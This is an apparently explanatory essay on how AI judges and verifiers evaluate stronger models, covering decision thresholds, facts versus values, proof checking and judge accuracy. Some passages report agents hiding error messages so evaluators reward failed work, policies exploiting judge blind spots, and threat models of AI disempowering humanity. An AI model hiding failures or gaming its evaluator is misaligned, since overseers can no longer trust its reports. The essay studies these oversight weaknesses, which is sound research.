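If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, a judge should flag an action to which it assigns a 3 percent chance of harm, even though by that estimate the action is almost certainly fine. The label "flagged as harmful" therefore mostly reflects the loss assigned to a miss, although it sounds like a factual finding. This can cause trouble when a developer measures the judge by plain accuracy, because about 97 in 100 such flags will count as errors. If the developer trains the judge to make fewer of them, it will become less cautious than these losses require.

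Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance to others. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be probable enough for inoculating pet monkeys but far from enough for children, and the hypothesis contains nothing about who will receive the vaccine. Since people may use the same hypothesis in many decisions, no single threshold can be right for all of them. Jeffrey also gives an example where a very low probability is enough to justify acting: if knowledge has a value of 1,000 and a wasted search has a value of −1, it is rational to search even when the chance of success is only 0.001.

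A judge should report a probability and let its users set the threshold. If it reports "3 percent", a hobby club's mailing list and a pharmacy can each decide whether that is safe enough. Reporting only "safe" applies the same threshold to both. If the developer doesn't set that threshold, the judge will presumably use one it learned in training, which nobody has written down.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgment. This isn't very convincing, because a forecaster can say 3 percent without treating that number as established, and a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts without accounting for the harm the event would do.

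The philosopher Heather Douglas makes a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointing out that scientists risk error well before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. For example, toxicologists who test whether a chemical causes cancer in animals have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. The people who use the results never see most of these choices, so they can't correct for them.

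Suppose a predictor consults an archive of 1,000 migrations without backups. In 20 the agent clearly lost data, and in 30 the logs are too damaged to tell. If the predictor counts the unclear cases as successes, the risk is 2 percent and the agent should skip the backup, but if it counts them as losses, the risk is 5 percent and the agent should make one. The user sees only one number and can't tell that the answer depended on how the predictor counted the 30 unclear cases.

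A defender of Jeffrey would tell the predictor to assign the unclear cases their own probability. If a third of them were probably losses, the risk is 3 percent, and calculating that requires no value judgment. This seems right in principle, but a judge with a limited budget, reading a log of 40,000 lines, has to decide which warnings to follow up and when to stop looking. It is reasonable to look harder where a mistake would do more harm, so some values do affect the probability. A developer can keep most of them out by asking the judge to report unclear cases separately and by stating how much effort each kind of error deserves.

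### Many beliefs and values fit the same verdict

Jeffrey's advice assumes that the judge can report its probabilities. Many judges report only a verdict, and different beliefs and values can lead to the same verdict, as in the backup example. These differences may stay hidden until new facts arrive.

Suppose two judges assess a plan that might expose customer records. The first puts the chance of a breach at 10 percent and the loss from one at 10. The second puts the chance at 1 percent and the loss at 100. Both calculate an expected loss of 1 and prefer this plan to a more secure one that costs 2. Then both learn that the true risk is 5 percent. The expected loss falls to 0.5 for the first judge, which still approves the plan, but rises to 5 for the second, which now rejects it. Before the risk was corrected, a developer might well have taken their agreement as a sign that both were right.

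Asking about similar plans does little to distinguish the two judges. Both assign an expected loss of 0.5 to a plan that halves the damage from a breach. A side bet would distinguish them, because a prize worth 1 if a breach happens has an expected value of 0.1 to one judge and 0.01 to the other. But this works only if the prize is worth the same whether or not the breach happens.

Decision theorists call the failure of that condition state-dependent utility. Let s be a state of the world that the action doesn't influence, such as whether an attacker is already inside the network. The value of an action is then Σ P(s) U(a, s). Choose any positive weight k(s) for each state, let K = Σ P(s) k(s), and define

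Q(s) = P(s) k(s) / K and W(a, s) = K U(a, s) / k(s)

The sum Σ Q(s) W(a, s) equals the original sum for every action, so someone who believes Q and values W makes the same choices as someone who believes P and values U. Leonard Savage's theorem derives a unique probability from a person's choices, but that uniqueness depends on deciding which outcomes count as equally good in every state.

The effect can be fairly large. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a breach, and expects that a breach would cost her her job and make a dollar worth twice as much to her. For a ticket that pays a dollar if the breach happens, she should be willing to pay up to about 9.5 cents, the price q at which 0.05 × 2 × (1 − q) equals 0.95 × q. Anyone who read her price as a probability would get nearly double her real estimate. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish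 and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that the probabilities people report can depend on their utilities through more than the payoffs of the elicitation itself. So even though Jeffrey's expert reports only a number, that number may partly reflect the expert's values.

An easy way to partly separate a language-model judge's values from its factual estimates is to state the risk in the prompt, vary it from 1 to 10 percent, and measure how quickly the score falls. If one judge rates the harm at 100 and another rates it at 10, the first judge's score will fall ten times as fast. This measures the values fairly directly, as long as the judge uses the stated risk instead of its own estimate and calculates consistently. A developer shouldn't take either for granted.

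Facts and values are even harder to separate in a verdict if the judge may also reason badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, plus a planner, which turns wants into actions. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, a judge that always rejects plans without backups may be competent and dislike data loss, or it may love data loss and reliably pick the opposite of what it wants.

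Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanation of a person's behavior. A planner that ignores rewards and simply does what the person does, paired with a reward of zero for everything, is about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the reward and the planner both reversed, that is almost equally complex. Choosing between these explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people mostly don't aim at the opposite of what they want. They compare the result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

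This result concerns what can be inferred from behavior without assumptions, and people routinely make such assumptions about each other without much trouble. A judge's written reasons are useful extra evidence, but they are also behavior. Taking them as sincere is another assumption, which a developer should make knowingly.

False beliefs have more immediate effects in training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. In one example, an agent installing software can hide error messages, so a failed installation leaves a clean log. An evaluator who assumes that a clean log means success gives it a good score, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. The evaluator's values are fine, since he or she would object to a hidden failure. But a developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that the evaluator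 doesn't mind hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues then asked whether a learner that knows how the evaluator forms beliefs could infer the evaluator's values. In general, it can infer them only up to a constant and an ambiguity, made up of differences in value that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. They tested this on four versions of two small simulated installation tasks. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted remaining ambiguity there.

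Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features. To get an evaluator's score, they multiply how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present by how much the evaluator values it, then add up the results. In their coding example, the features are vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the value the evaluator places on vulnerabilities is multiplied by zero in every score. The scores are equally compatible with an evaluator who hates vulnerabilities and one who likes them, so a system learning from the scores could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

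Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, solves the problem. The evaluator believes this piece differs from the misjudged one only in having a vulnerability, so the difference between their scores shows how much the evaluator penalizes vulnerabilities. The learner therefore gets the evaluator's values right even though the evaluator still misjudges one piece of code. This is encouraging for weak judges, because a developer can learn what a judge values from easy cases and use a stronger predictor to find the same features in hard ones.

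Separating facts from values in a verdict requires knowing what the judge believes and which features its beliefs are about. Lang and Forré mention a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", in which every bad verdict comes from a false belief about how much goodness is present. The model is mathematically valid, but anyone who knew how much goodness each action contains would not need the judge. So a developer has to choose the features, and a poor choice can make a disagreement about values look like a disagreement about facts.

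### Intentions, rights and rules

So far we have assumed that a good verdict depends only on an action's consequences. Moral verdicts also depend on what the agent meant to do, whose permission it had and which rules it broke.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that people's values affect their answers to the seemingly factual question of whether someone acted intentionally. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care about the environment, and starts the program. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 percent of its readers said he helped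 the environment intentionally. In both versions, the chairman knows how the program will affect the environment and doesn't care.

A second experiment, with 42 people and a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill, gave a similar result. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent called this intentional, compared with 30 percent when it moved them out. Across both experiments, people's ratings of the agents' blame in the harmful versions averaged 4.8 out of 6, while their ratings of praise in the helpful ones averaged 1.4. According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of possible explanations, other researchers have replicated the asymmetry with many kinds of side effect and in different cultures and age groups.

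There are two general kinds of explanation. One is that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral, so people are using the word correctly. The other is that the concept isn't moral and people say "intentionally" for some other reason, for example because denying it would sound like an excuse. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, also object that Knobe's interpretation relies on an abstract summary of the chairman story that differs significantly from the text people read. A judge faces much the same practical problem under either explanation. If the form treats "did the agent do this intentionally?" as a factual question, the answer will depend partly on how bad the result was.

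Language models show the effect too, at least after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) was an early attempt to measure it, but GPT-3.5's answers were too uniform for the planned analysis to make sense. The model gave the chairman "a lot of blame" in 100 percent of runs on the harmful story and "a lot of praise" in 99.2 percent of runs on the helpful one.

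*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) asked small open models to rate intentionality from 0 to 10 in 80 short scenarios of this kind, then compared the average rating for harmful side effects with the average for helpful ones.

| Model | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 1.60 |
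| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who saw 20 of the scenarios showed a difference of 3.15. The models are small by current standards and the human sample is tiny, so the comparison is rough, but the change after fine-tuning is large in every model. That change matters here because judges are normally fine-tuned models. The effect was also largest in the largest model, which gives little reason to hope that it will disappear in more capable judges.

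Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal activations at one layer with those of the original model. This is a broad intervention, because the replaced activations contain everything the model has computed up to that layer. Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness also fell from 56 to 46 percent. A simpler approach is to change the question. A developer can ask what the agent expected to happen and whether it would have acted differently without the side effect. Both answers are clear from Knobe's stories, and they are the same in the harmful and helpful versions.

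A more basic objection to the formula is that it leaves out rights and rules. Suppose the agent finds an engineer's password in a configuration file and uses it to finish the migration ten minutes sooner. No data leaks, and the engineer would have agreed if asked. If we count only rows, downtime and leaks, this plan beats asking first. Many people would still say the agent had no right to use the password.

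The standard reply is to count how the agent acted as part of the outcome. One outcome is then "the migration succeeded and the agent used a password without permission", and we can set its score under U as low as we like. Philosophers call this consequentializing, and James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended versions of it. With enough detail in the outcomes, the formula can reproduce the verdicts of almost any moral theory.

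But this changes what U measures. Suppose every violation of a customer's privacy lowers U by 1, whoever commits it. If the agent can prevent five violations by other people by reading one customer's private messages, U is higher if it reads them. Someone who thinks the agent must not do this has to make the agent's own violation lower U by more, say 10. Now suppose that reading the messages today would prevent five later violations by the agent itself. Reading them lowers U by 10 and not reading them lowers it by 50, so U is again higher if the agent reads them. To prevent that, today's violation has to lower U by more than the later ones combined. U now measures how good the world is from the standpoint of this agent at this moment, and Hanson's voters could not agree on one such number for everybody.

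Absolute rules are even harder to express as a sum over outcomes. If the penalty for a violation is 10, a benefit of 11 justifies it. If the penalty is infinite, any plan with the slightest chance of a violation is infinitely bad, and the formula can't rank the plans an agent actually has. A limit on the probability of breaking a rule, like the one in Scientist AI's guardrail, avoids both problems and gives the predictor a well-defined probability to estimate, but it is a separate test outside the sum.

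### Which verdicts split well

Facts and values separate most cleanly for results that a system records and the shop can price in advance, such as lost rows, hours offline and refunds. A predictor can give probabilities for these results, someone can check the probabilities if the results arrive soon enough, and the shop can use the same list of costs for many plans. Facts and values also separate well in accept-or-reject verdicts on such results once the judge reports a probability and the shop sets the threshold.

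Rules about recorded actions separate facts from values nearly as well. The access log can show whether the agent used a password that nobody had given it, and the shop can decide how sure it wants to be. Rules that use the words "reckless" or "intentional" need rewriting first. "Reckless" has to be replaced with how large the risk was and what benefit it brought, and "intentional" with what the agent expected and what it would have done otherwise. Choosing these replacements is a value judgment, but the developer can make it once, openly, and have people check it.

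Separating facts from values works badly when people disagree about which facts matter, as in deciding whether a message demeans customers or whether someone who clicked through a long notice really consented. In such cases it seems better to let the judge, or a person, give the whole verdict, and to use the stronger model only to point out facts they may have missed. Manipulation is probably the worst case. A judge may need very little foresight to notice that a closing report is manipulative, because the evidence is on the page, but the judge is also the report's target.

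## When checking is easier than producing

A developer who has separated the facts in a verdict from the values still needs a judge that gets the facts right, and the policy may know far more about them than the judge does. The main reason for hope is that a judge doesn't have to be able to produce work to check it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a standard example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given them can confirm the answer in a split second. A cheap laptop could check factors from the most capable system ever built, even if that system was dishonest.

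### Certificates

The two primes are a certificate, meaning evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. Computer scientists use this idea to define NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, even when the problem is large. Suppose the shop has 40 database tables with known copying times and wants to know whether some set of them would exactly fill a one-hour maintenance window. There are 2^40 possible sets, about 1.1 trillion. If the agent names eleven tables, the judge only has to add their copying times and check that the total is one hour.

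If the agent reports that no set fits, the judge has a much harder time checking the answer. It can't confirm the report by adding up one list, and as far as anyone knows, such answers have no short certificate in general. Many of the claims a reviewer cares about are also claims that something doesn't exist, such as a security hole in a script. A working attack proves that there is a hole, but there is no comparably short way to prove that there are none.

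Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October 2026, announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This stronger assumption holds that the time needed to solve a standard NP problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. So such problems are easier to solve, at least in theory, than many researchers had assumed. This makes little difference to a judge, because a faster solver doesn't make the answers any harder to check.

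A judge can rely on a certificate only if it is short enough to check in full, it covers everything that matters to the verdict, and the judge can follow it. In the migration, the agent could supply a checksum for every table, a number computed from the contents that would almost certainly change if any record did. A judge with access to both databases could recompute the checksums in minutes. They would show that the records arrived intact, but not that the shop stayed open. A log of every query might cover both points but run to millions of lines. An argument that no order can get lost during the switch might be short and complete, yet useless to a judge that can't follow it.

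People can easily miss that a check is incomplete. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku and a website like Instagram as examples of work that is much easier to check than to produce. Checking a Sudoku grid shows whether the whole solution is correct, but someone who spends ten minutes using the website learns that the photos load, not whether an attacker could read private messages.

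### How far the advantage extends

Paul Christiano thinks evaluation is generally easier than generation, especially in research and development. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post about automating alignment research, also calls this "a very general principle" and applies it to alignment research. If that is right, people could safely hand over a lot of work they couldn't do themselves.

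John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the principle that checking is easier than producing does not hold in general. He points out that people get the intuition from NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside that class, producing something can be easier than checking it. For example, a beginner can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

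Christiano answers that a checker doesn't have to handle every possible program. If someone submits one that stops only if some obscure conjecture in logic is true, the checker can reject it and ask for another. A judge can do the same, which keeps its true negative rate high but lowers its true positive rate. Suppose 90 percent of the agent's migrations are sound, and the judge can confirm 30 percent of the sound ones and rejects everything else. Out of 100 migrations, it accepts 27, all of them sound, and rejects the other 63 sound ones. This is wasteful but safe. It stops working when the judge can't follow the policy's best solutions, because requiring checkable work then loses part of the benefit of using a stronger policy.

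Wentworth's other examples are closer to ordinary work. A customer who outsources part of an app wants to know that the code does the right thing and has no security holes. Formal tools can check this in principle, but specifying what the customer wants in a form the tools can use may take as much work as writing the code. Non-experts also don't know what to ask. A beginner checks that the program runs, while an experienced programmer also considers how hard it will be to modify later. Wentworth adds that refrigerators and other household goods may have flaws that buyers never notice. One reply is that this shows only that checking is hard, since building a better refrigerator is harder still.

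For a weaker model to judge a more capable one, checking has to be easier than producing by enough to make up for the capability gap. If checking a migration is only slightly easier than writing one, the judge must be nearly as capable as the agent. Checking a factorization is so much easier than finding one that a far weaker judge can do it, but few tasks have such a large difference.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about plans powerful enough to decide humanity's future. He argues that no person could check such a plan if it came from a system far more capable than people, for much the same reason that no one can foresee every path his wish-granting device might take. Christiano finds this overconfident, though he agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

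All three views are consistent with factoring. Christiano's principle holds, Wentworth can accept it because factoring has a certificate, and Yudkowsky's claim is about plans. A business strategy is harder to judge. Suppose the agent writes a sixty-page plan recommending that the shop close its warehouse and have suppliers ship directly to customers. An owner who could never have written the plan may still notice that it assumes sales will double, or that it leaves out the cost of returns. So Christiano seems right that finding faults takes less skill than drafting the plan. But to accept the plan, the owner has to believe it has no serious fault, and that claim has no certificate. Wentworth's objection is strongest here, because the owner may not know to worry about supplier contracts.

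Yudkowsky's argument is stronger the further ahead the planner is. A vastly better planner's strategy would probably work for reasons the owner wouldn't have found, and it could also fail or do harm for such reasons. But the argument is hard to establish for every possible plan, because a planner could restrict itself to plans whose important steps people can check. The disagreement is then over whether any such plan would be powerful enough, and neither side can prove its answer.

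### Models checking olympiad proofs

Proofs in ordinary language fall between factoring and strategy. Everything needed to judge a proof should be on the page, but the reader has to notice when a step lacks a justification. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They graded strictly, so a step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, and 58 percent of the steps passed.

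The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. The table gives some of these models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A judge that accepts every step scores 50.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 |
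| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.3 | 57.0 |

The weaker judges did badly because they accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap in the proof.

Pandit and colleagues tested whether checking is easier than solving by having the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. On all but a few problems, the model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. They took this as some reason for optimism that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

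The comparison is a weak test, however, because a model's grading accuracy can exceed its solve rate even when it misses most errors. If a model gets 58 percent of its steps right and then accepts every step, it agrees with the human graders 58 percent of the time, which ties its solve rate. If it also catches one error in ten without rejecting any correct steps, its grading accuracy rises to 62 percent. Grading accuracy exceeds the solve rate whenever the model catches more errors than it wrongly rejects correct steps. Because the solve rate counts steps, it also overstates how well a model solves whole problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

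Each model also checked work at its own level of ability, so the comparison doesn't test a weaker judge on a stronger model's work. The results for all 29 judges are less encouraging about that case. Pandit and colleagues note that the judges' ranking roughly follows their mathematical ability, and suggest that a judge may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check at all. That level could still be below the policy's. These are 2025 models, and current ones are much better at both solving and checking.

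### Spending more on checking

A judge can also make up for limited ability by reasoning longer. In *Hard2Verify*, letting the small model gpt-oss-20B reason at greater length raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. This score is low if either the true positive rate or the true negative rate is low. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments barely helped.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made extra checking part of training. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The researchers then trained a verifier, a model that judges proofs, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians'. But the verifier could get the full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if the faults it reported weren't there. So the researchers trained a second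 model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. After they added its ratings to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, by the meta-verifier's own assessment, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. As this prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and a single check might miss them, so Shao and colleagues ran many independent analyses of each new proof. An analysis that reported a fault counted only if a majority of several meta-checks confirmed the fault. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses had given it, or a 1 if no fault was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and trained the next verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, these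 automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

Suppose one analysis has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular error. On average, only about three analyses in 64 will find it, so a majority vote will almost certainly pass the proof. But the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.95^64, or about 4 percent. A rule that acts on a few confirmed objections can therefore catch errors that the verifier usually overlooks.

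Confirming a fault seems to be easier than finding one, for people as well as language models. 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular-science outlet, describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get almost 90 percent right. When the organizers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that several of those solutions contained subtle errors. The organizers rechecked them and raised its score to 49 out of 50. The experts had missed the mistakes in their own solutions but could confirm them once a stronger solver had pointed them out.

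The 4 percent figure assumes that every analysis has some chance of finding the error. If the verifier has never learned to notice a certain kind of gap, all 64,000 analyses will miss it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a recent example. A checking system called OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review, although their main conclusions still held.

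Mathematicians who graded DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. But each round of training started the prover from the verifier's weights, so the two were always close in ability. The method shows that extra computation can keep a judge useful as the mistakes of an equally capable model become harder to find, but not that a judge can fall steadily further behind and make up the difference with more attempts.

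### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof checker catches errors that no reader would notice. In Lean, the best-known system, the prover writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker's ability doesn't matter, because it needs no insight into why the proof works. 果壳 reported in November 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, passed such a check, though at about 17 million lines it was too long for anyone to read in full.

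Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof, and it may have others.

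A bigger concern is whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have an easy proof, which Lean would correctly accept.

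An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but harder theorems depend on many definitions. Xena reports that the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The statement of another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions that nobody is known to have checked carefully. A simpler mismatch occurs when the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, as with about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but readers could easily assume so when told that a paper comes with Lean code.

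OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how much judgment checking can take. Its ordinary-language version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five experts, who could rely on a computer to check that the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

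The committee's statement doesn't describe the weakness, but one could easily arise. Physicists and mathematicians have lists of axioms that any quantum field theory of this kind should satisfy. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had already proved in Lean that the free bosonic field, a much simpler theory in which particles don't interact, satisfies one such list in four dimensions. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true without establishing anything about Yang–Mills. To rule this out, someone has to know what makes a theory Yang–Mills and write it down. Douglas and colleagues spent part of early November comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They also found that the submission failed to credit earlier work properly, which no proof checker would have detected.

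Five experts could do this without being able to produce the proof, because stating a theorem takes far less work than proving it. But if a policy in training supplies both the theorem and the proof, it earns reward for any provable theorem that the judge mistakes for the one requested. Developers can prevent this by having people write and check the statement before the policy starts work. That is feasible for a theorem, and perhaps for "every customer record arrives unchanged", but nobody knows how to write such a statement for the plan to close the warehouse.

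## How judge accuracy changes as the judged model improves

When no proof checker can settle whether an answer is right, a judge has to read the answer and look for mistakes. A better judged model makes fewer mistakes, but if the remaining ones are harder to notice, an unchanged judge will miss a larger share of them. This is easiest to study on questions with known answers, because researchers can keep the judge fixed, change the judged model and count the errors the judge misses.

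### Errors that hang together

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had fifteen models answer the same questions and then judge each other's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 math problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that mostly test reasoning about a text. Each model answered every question 64 times, and its share of correct answers measured its ability. The judges saw up to eight of each model's answers to a question, half of them correct where possible. Without an answer key, they reasoned in writing before labeling each answer correct or incorrect.

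The policy's ability had little effect on how judges treated correct answers. Most true positive rates were above 70 percent, and they approached 100 percent for the strongest policies. However, judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the policy improved. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. True negative rates fell similarly in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge.

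Strong models may fail mainly on harder questions, where any judge would struggle, so Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every policy had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer per policy for each question. The decline in judge accuracy therefore comes from the answers and not from the choice of questions.

Their explanation is that a strong model's wrong answers are usually coherent. For example, the model might overlook a case early on, and every later step is consistent with that omission. A weaker model is more likely to contradict itself or get a sum wrong, which a judge can notice without knowing how to solve the problem. In the migration, a weak agent might report 9,000 customers in one line and 9,400 in another. A stronger agent might assume that each customer has only one address and write a script, a test and a report that are all consistent with this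 assumption. The customer counts would then match, even though the migration had dropped every customer's second address.

To test the explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in answers from more capable models. This fits the explanation fairly well, although GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model and may have missed some of the stronger models' errors.

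Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder questions, but the share of incorrect answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. This is probably because judges often solve the question themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the question wrong may reject a correct answer. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard questions, 39.1 percent of its written assessments contained this kind of mistake.

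A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. If the policy's errors fall evenly on the two wrong options, the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, so its true negative rate is 50 percent. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

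Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These judges caught more errors on easy questions than on hard ones and, like the other judges, caught a smaller share of errors when the judged model was stronger. All fifteen models in the main study date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but the explanation does not depend on a particular generation of models.

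### Better accepted answers, more accepted errors

A falling true negative rate doesn't necessarily make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers from any policy. The first policy is right half the time, and the judge rejects 80 percent of its wrong answers. The second is right 80 percent of the time, but the judge rejects only 40 percent of its wrong answers. Given 100 answers from each, the judge accepts 45 correct and 10 wrong answers from the first policy, and 72 correct and 12 wrong answers from the second. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore rises from about 82 percent to about 86 percent.

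| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 86% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 11% | 50% |

The judge accepts 60 percent of the second policy's errors, up from 20 percent of the first's. Anyone who checks only accepted answers will instead see an improvement, from 82 to 86 percent correct. Filtering with the judge raised accuracy by 32 percentage points for the first policy but raises it by only 6 for the second, and half of the second policy's answers that the judge rejects are correct.

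If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the correct share of accepted answers is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). With p at 0.8 and t at 0.9, this share falls to the first policy's 82 percent only when f reaches 0.8, meaning the judge catches only 20 percent of errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught slightly less than 20 percent when it judged Qwen3-32B's math answers.

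This matters less for ranking policies than for training them. The judge still ranks the two policies correctly, accepting 55 answers from the first and 84 from the second, and its accuracy falls only from 85 to 80 percent. But if a developer uses acceptance as a reward, a correct answer from the first policy receives on average 0.7 more than a wrong one, while a correct answer from the second receives only 0.3 more. The reward signal is less than half as strong, even before the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors.

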